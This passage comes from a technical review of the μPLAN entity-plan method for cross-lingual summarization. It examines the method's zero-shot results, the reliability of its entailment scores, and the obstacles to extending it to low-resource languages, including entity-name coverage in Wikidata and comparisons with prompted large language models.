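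Huot and colleagues averaged the scores over thousands of summaries, which cancels out much of the random error but doesn't remove a systematic bias, such as a preference for short, vague sentences that are hard to contradict. That bias probably doesn't explain μPLAN's lead, because its summaries in the paper's examples are mostly longer and more detailed than the baseline's. The human raters also found μPLAN's summaries of English documents more accurate. There are no human ratings of summaries written in English to check the scores against.

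## Does the plan help with languages that have little data?

Huot and colleagues left low-resource languages to future work. They instead tested zero-shot transfer, where a model summarizes English documents in a language without having trained on examples of English documents with summaries in that language. The test languages were Czech, German and French, which all have plenty of data. The plan raised ROUGE-L in all three, but the scores were still only about half as high as with full training.

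### Withholding a language pair

For the Czech test, the researchers removed all 134,996 pairs of English documents and Czech summaries from the training data. They kept the pairs of English documents with English, German or French summaries, and added Czech documents with Czech summaries. The model then had to summarize English documents in Czech. The German and French tests worked the same way.

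Huot and colleagues included the Czech documents to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while learning a new task. A model fine-tuned only to write English, German and French might no longer write Czech when asked to. They reasonably assume that summaries in the document's own language are easier to find than cross-lingual ones, but low-resource languages often have few of either. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (Palen-Michel and Lignos, 2025) covers 18 languages, many of which had fewer than 1,000 documents with summaries in the same language.

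The model also has to write plans that put English names beside Czech ones, though without the English-to-Czech pairs, its training data has no such plans. For example, the plan for an English article on Richard Brauer needs the entry *number theory & teorie čísel*. To write it, the model has to apply the pattern it learned from German and French and take the Czech name from its other training.

The table gives the results from the 2024 version of the paper. "Full" means μPLAN trained with the pair included.

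| Summary language | ROUGE-L, no plan | ROUGE-L, μPLAN | ROUGE-L, full | Entailment, no plan | Entailment, μPLAN | Entailment, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 15.10 | 18.64 | 33.18 | 34.95 | 39.04 | 37.70 |
| German | 17.50 | 19.18 | 38.94 | 45.51 | 48.80 | 42.98 |
| French | 18.54 | 23.61 | 41.57 | 45.51 | 45.96 | 52.72 |

When a language pair was withheld from training, the plan added between 1.68 and 5.07 points of ROUGE-L, compared with less than half a point for the same languages under full training. So the plan seems to help more when the pair is missing, but it made up for only 8% to 22% of what the end-to-end baseline lost.

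A translate-last pipeline doesn't need English documents with Czech summaries either. It scored 26.26 on ROUGE-L for Czech, 28.47 for German and 31.59 for French in the paper's main experiment, about 8 to 9 points more than zero-shot μPLAN. Huot and colleagues compare zero-shot μPLAN only with the baseline without plans. The pipeline looks like the better choice by this measure where good machine translation exists, as it does for these three languages. Zero-shot μPLAN would be more useful for a language without a good translation system, but the experiment didn't include such a language.

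Huot and colleagues conclude that planning helps the model transfer what it has learned about the task to a new language pair. Another possibility is that the plan helps the model write in the right language. In the Czech test, the model had learned to write Czech summaries only from Czech documents, so it might sometimes respond to an English document in English, German or French. A plan full of Czech names would make it more likely to write in Czech. This would raise ROUGE-L even if the model had become no better at summarizing. The paper doesn't report how often the summaries were in the right language, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

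### The entailment scores

The two versions of the paper give different results for German. In the May 2023 version, Huot and colleagues gave the baseline an entailment score of 48.80 and μPLAN 45.51, and claimed an improvement only in ROUGE-L. In the 2024 version, they reported the same two scores the other way round and claimed an improvement on both measures, without explaining the change. μPLAN's average entailment gain across the three languages is 2.6 points with the 2024 figures and 0.4 with the 2023 figures.

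The scores are strange in either version. Five of the six are higher than the same system's score with full training. The French baseline, for example, rose from 40.83 to 45.51 when all its English-to-French examples were removed. Removing the relevant training data is unlikely to make a model more faithful while halving its overlap with the reference summaries. The classifier's scores probably reflect something other than faithfulness.

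The cause could be summaries in the wrong language. The classifier gives higher scores when both texts are in English. With full training, English summaries of English documents scored 53.54 without plans and 56.16 with them. If a model sometimes wrote English when asked for German, its ROUGE-L would fall and its entailment score could rise. Short, vague summaries could have a similar effect. Without information on the language and length of the outputs, the entailment scores are weak evidence that planning makes zero-shot summaries more faithful.

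### A test on news articles

Huot and colleagues also tested their Wikipedia-trained models on CrossSum, a dataset of news articles with summaries of one or two sentences. For English articles, μPLAN raised the average entailment score across all the summary languages tested from 31.38 to 43.53. Average ROUGE-L rose only slightly, from 9.15 to 9.33.

CrossSum covers 45 languages, but the models had been fine-tuned on only four. The authors attribute the low ROUGE-L scores to catastrophic forgetting in many of the language pairs. This makes the 12-point entailment gain hard to interpret. If a model writes English when asked for Japanese, the classifier may label every sentence as supported by the article, but the summary is useless to someone who reads only Japanese. Some of CrossSum's languages have little data, but the paper gives no separate results for them, and an average dominated by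 languages the models have forgotten can't show whether planning helps with low-data languages.

The English-to-French result is easier to interpret, because the models had trained on that pair and only the type of text was new. ROUGE-L rose from 22.03 to 23.10 and entailment from 33.39 to 47.63. This is good evidence that the higher entailment scores aren't limited to Wikipedia. But French also had by far the largest entailment gain in the main experiment, so other languages might benefit less. The result also doesn't test whether the plan helps with a language the models hadn't trained on.

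### The pair with the least data

Czech to English had the fewest training examples of any pair in the main experiments. It is also the only pair on which μPLAN scored below the baseline on ROUGE-L.

| Document language | Training pairs | ROUGE-L, no plan | ROUGE-L, μPLAN | Entailment, no plan | Entailment, μPLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 48,519 | 33.30 | 32.82 | 30.14 | 30.81 |
| French | 283,182 | 33.22 | 34.20 | 32.58 | 39.34 |
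| German | 344,438 | 33.70 | 34.32 | 35.22 | 41.16 |

μPLAN also trailed slightly on two other overlap measures for Czech, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. Its entailment score rose by 0.67 points, compared with about 6 or 7 for German and French.

Three language pairs are too few to show that the shortage of data caused this result. French has fewer examples than German but gained more on both measures, and the result could also be explained by something about the Czech documents or by how well the classifier works on Czech. Still, Czech is the closest the main experiments come to a shortage of data, and the plan hardly helped there. Even 48,519 examples is not a small number by low-resource standards, where a language pair may have fewer than 1,000.

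This seems to conflict with the zero-shot results, where the plan helped more when the language pair was missing from the training data. The two could be consistent if the zero-shot gains came largely from writing in the right language, which isn't an issue in the Czech-to-English task because the model always writes in English. The obvious test would be to vary the amount of training data while keeping the language pair the same, but the paper has no such experiment.

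### What an extension would need

To train μPLAN on a new language, researchers need documents with summaries, a way to identify the entities in each summary, and the entities' names in both languages. Wikipedia supplied all three for Czech, German and French, but it supplies much less for many other languages.

The XWikis method needs articles with a substantial body as well as a lead, but Palen-Michel and Lignos found that many Wikipedia articles in the languages they studied are very short. After they removed articles with fewer than five sentences, Khmer had only about as many usable articles as it had training examples in their news dataset.

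For text outside Wikipedia, Huot and colleagues suggest finding the entities with ReFinED, an existing entity linker. Such tools depend on the language. *Think Before You Link* (2026) points out that matching a foreign-language mention to the English entry is harder when the knowledge base covers the entity in few languages.

*Using Multimodal and Language-Agnostic Sentence Embeddings for Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports this problem. Its summarizer has a module that extracts the named entities from the document and places them before the summary, somewhat like an entity chain. The module lists entities from the whole document, while μPLAN lists only those intended for the summary. On French news, the module cut the share of named entities in the summaries that did not appear in the document from 58.5% to 34.2% in the summarizer's best version, close to the 34.0% in the human-written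 references. The researchers left the module out for documents in low-resource languages because accurate entity-recognition tools were scarce.

Their module has to process the document, whereas μPLAN's training plans come from the reference summary, so μPLAN needs software that can identify entities in the summary's language. Software for English could do this for Swahili documents with English summaries, but English documents with Swahili summaries would require software that works in Swahili. An extension would therefore be easier for summaries in English, although the paper mainly focuses on summarizing English documents in other languages.

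**Names.** Wikidata's coverage also varies greatly by language. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, analyzed about 6.5 million entries on people in August 2026. All had an English name, but the share with a name in other languages was much lower:

| Language | Entries on people with a name in that language (%) |
|---|---|
| Swahili | 5.1 |
| Hindi | 18.2 |
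| Mandarin Chinese | 41.5 |
| Spanish | 54.1 |
| French | 62.5 |
| German | 68.2 |

These figures exclude places, organizations and concepts, which make up much of a typical μPLAN plan, and include many obscure people whom a summary would seldom mention. But popular entities lack names too. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) considered only entities whose Wikipedia pages had at least 100 views in a year. Even among the most popular tenth, many lacked names in German, Spanish or French. For the least popular group, coverage in Japanese and Chinese was below 15%.

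A missing name isn't always a serious problem. μPLAN tolerated the random loss of 30% of its entities, and a person's English name can often be used unchanged in Swahili, which has the same alphabet, though not in Hindi. No experiment tested plans in which most names were missing.

Existing labels can also be in the wrong script. *Mining Wikidata for Name Resources for African Languages* (2021) looked for names of people, places and organizations in 48 languages and found them in only 28. Tigrinya, which is not normally written in Latin letters, had fewer than 500 names, and about 85% of its labels for people contained only Latin letters. A model trained on these labels would learn to use Latin-script names in its Tigrinya plans.

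Names may still be easier to find than text. *Which Are the Low-Resource Languages of the Semantic Web?* (Mbengue, Monnin and colleagues, 2026) found that Wikidata tends to have labels for substantially more entities in a language than that language's Wikipedia has articles. But it also found that most written languages have very little of either.

### Prompting a large model instead

Prompting a general-purpose language model avoids most of these requirements, since it needs few or no training examples. In the PaLM 2 test, Huot and colleagues gave the model only one example because a second would not fit in the input. They describe PaLM 2 as having 340 billion parameters, about 90 times as many as μPLAN's model.

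The fully trained μPLAN had a higher ROUGE-L than PaLM 2 on English documents, but it had learned from more than 100,000 examples per language pair. Without cross-lingual training examples, μPLAN, the smaller model, matched the references less well than PaLM 2 did in 2023 with one example. PaLM 2 scored 28.64 for Czech, 32.83 for German and 39.93 for French, 10 to 16 points above zero-shot μPLAN, even though it often wrote English when asked for Czech. Its entailment scores were lower, at 32 to 34, but the zero-shot entailment scores are doubtful.

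Early results for low-resource languages were much worse. In *Low-Resource Cross-Lingual Summarization through Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, Park, Hwang and Lee (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model Mistral 7B on CrossSum. They paired English with Thai, Gujarati, Marathi, Pashto, Burmese and Sinhala, and gave the models up to two examples. For summaries in English, a small fine-tuned mT5 model scored between 19.1 and 24.8 on ROUGE-L, while no prompted model exceeded 12.7. For summaries of English documents in the other six languages, no prompted model exceeded 9.4, and all three scored zero for Pashto in every setting.

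These figures probably exaggerate how bad the summaries were. ROUGE penalizes different wording, and it depends on splitting text into words or smaller units, which is difficult in some languages. In a 2026 study, Ryu and colleagues tried several ways of splitting the text and still found ROUGE unreliable for certain low-resource languages. Models from early 2024 are also a poor guide to current ones.

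Palen-Michel and Lignos made a broader comparison in December 2025, though each summary was in the same language as its document. They prompted six open models with up to 70 billion parameters and compared them with a small mT5 model fine-tuned on many languages together. The mT5 model did better on most measures. In the seven languages they compared in most detail, its ROUGE-L lead over the best prompted model ranged from about 1 point for Haitian Creole to 16 for Khmer. Training on all the languages together also usually worked better than training on one language alone, even when the single-language training included extra machine-made examples, so data from other languages can help without an explicit plan.

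Some of the prompted models had the same problem as PaLM 2. Mixtral wrote English in 76% of its Khmer summaries and 65% of its Amharic ones. Aya-101, a model built for many languages, almost never did. The larger models usually answered in the right language but sometimes added comments in English. The best direct prompting gave better results than asking a model to translate the document into English, summarize it and translate the summary back.

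The study had no human raters. The researchers used another language model as a judge, and it tended to rate the larger prompted models above mT5, but they suspect it is less reliable in these languages. They also didn't test the strongest commercial models, which are now far more capable, so mT5's lead may not hold against them.

Two approaches from 2026 try to connect languages without naming any entities. The sentence-embedding summarizer converts each sentence, whatever its language, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then writes a French summary from those numbers. Trained only on French examples and without its entity module, it beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama model in 13 of 14 low-resource languages. It also beat a translate-first pipeline in 10 of the 12 languages for which the researchers had a translation system. These results use BERTScore, which compares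 the meaning of a summary with that of the reference, so they don't show whether the summaries were faithful. Some of the test sets were also tiny, with only 17 documents for Burmese.

Ryu and colleagues took a language model's internal representations from summarizing in English, suppressed the parts specific to English, and used the rest to steer its summaries in other languages. This consistently improved summaries in languages with a lot of data, but helped less in some languages with little, probably because the model represents those languages less like English. In October 2026, Dani and Sathe still described cross-lingual summarization for Indian languages as challenging, and they left better factual consistency and more robust human evaluation to future work.
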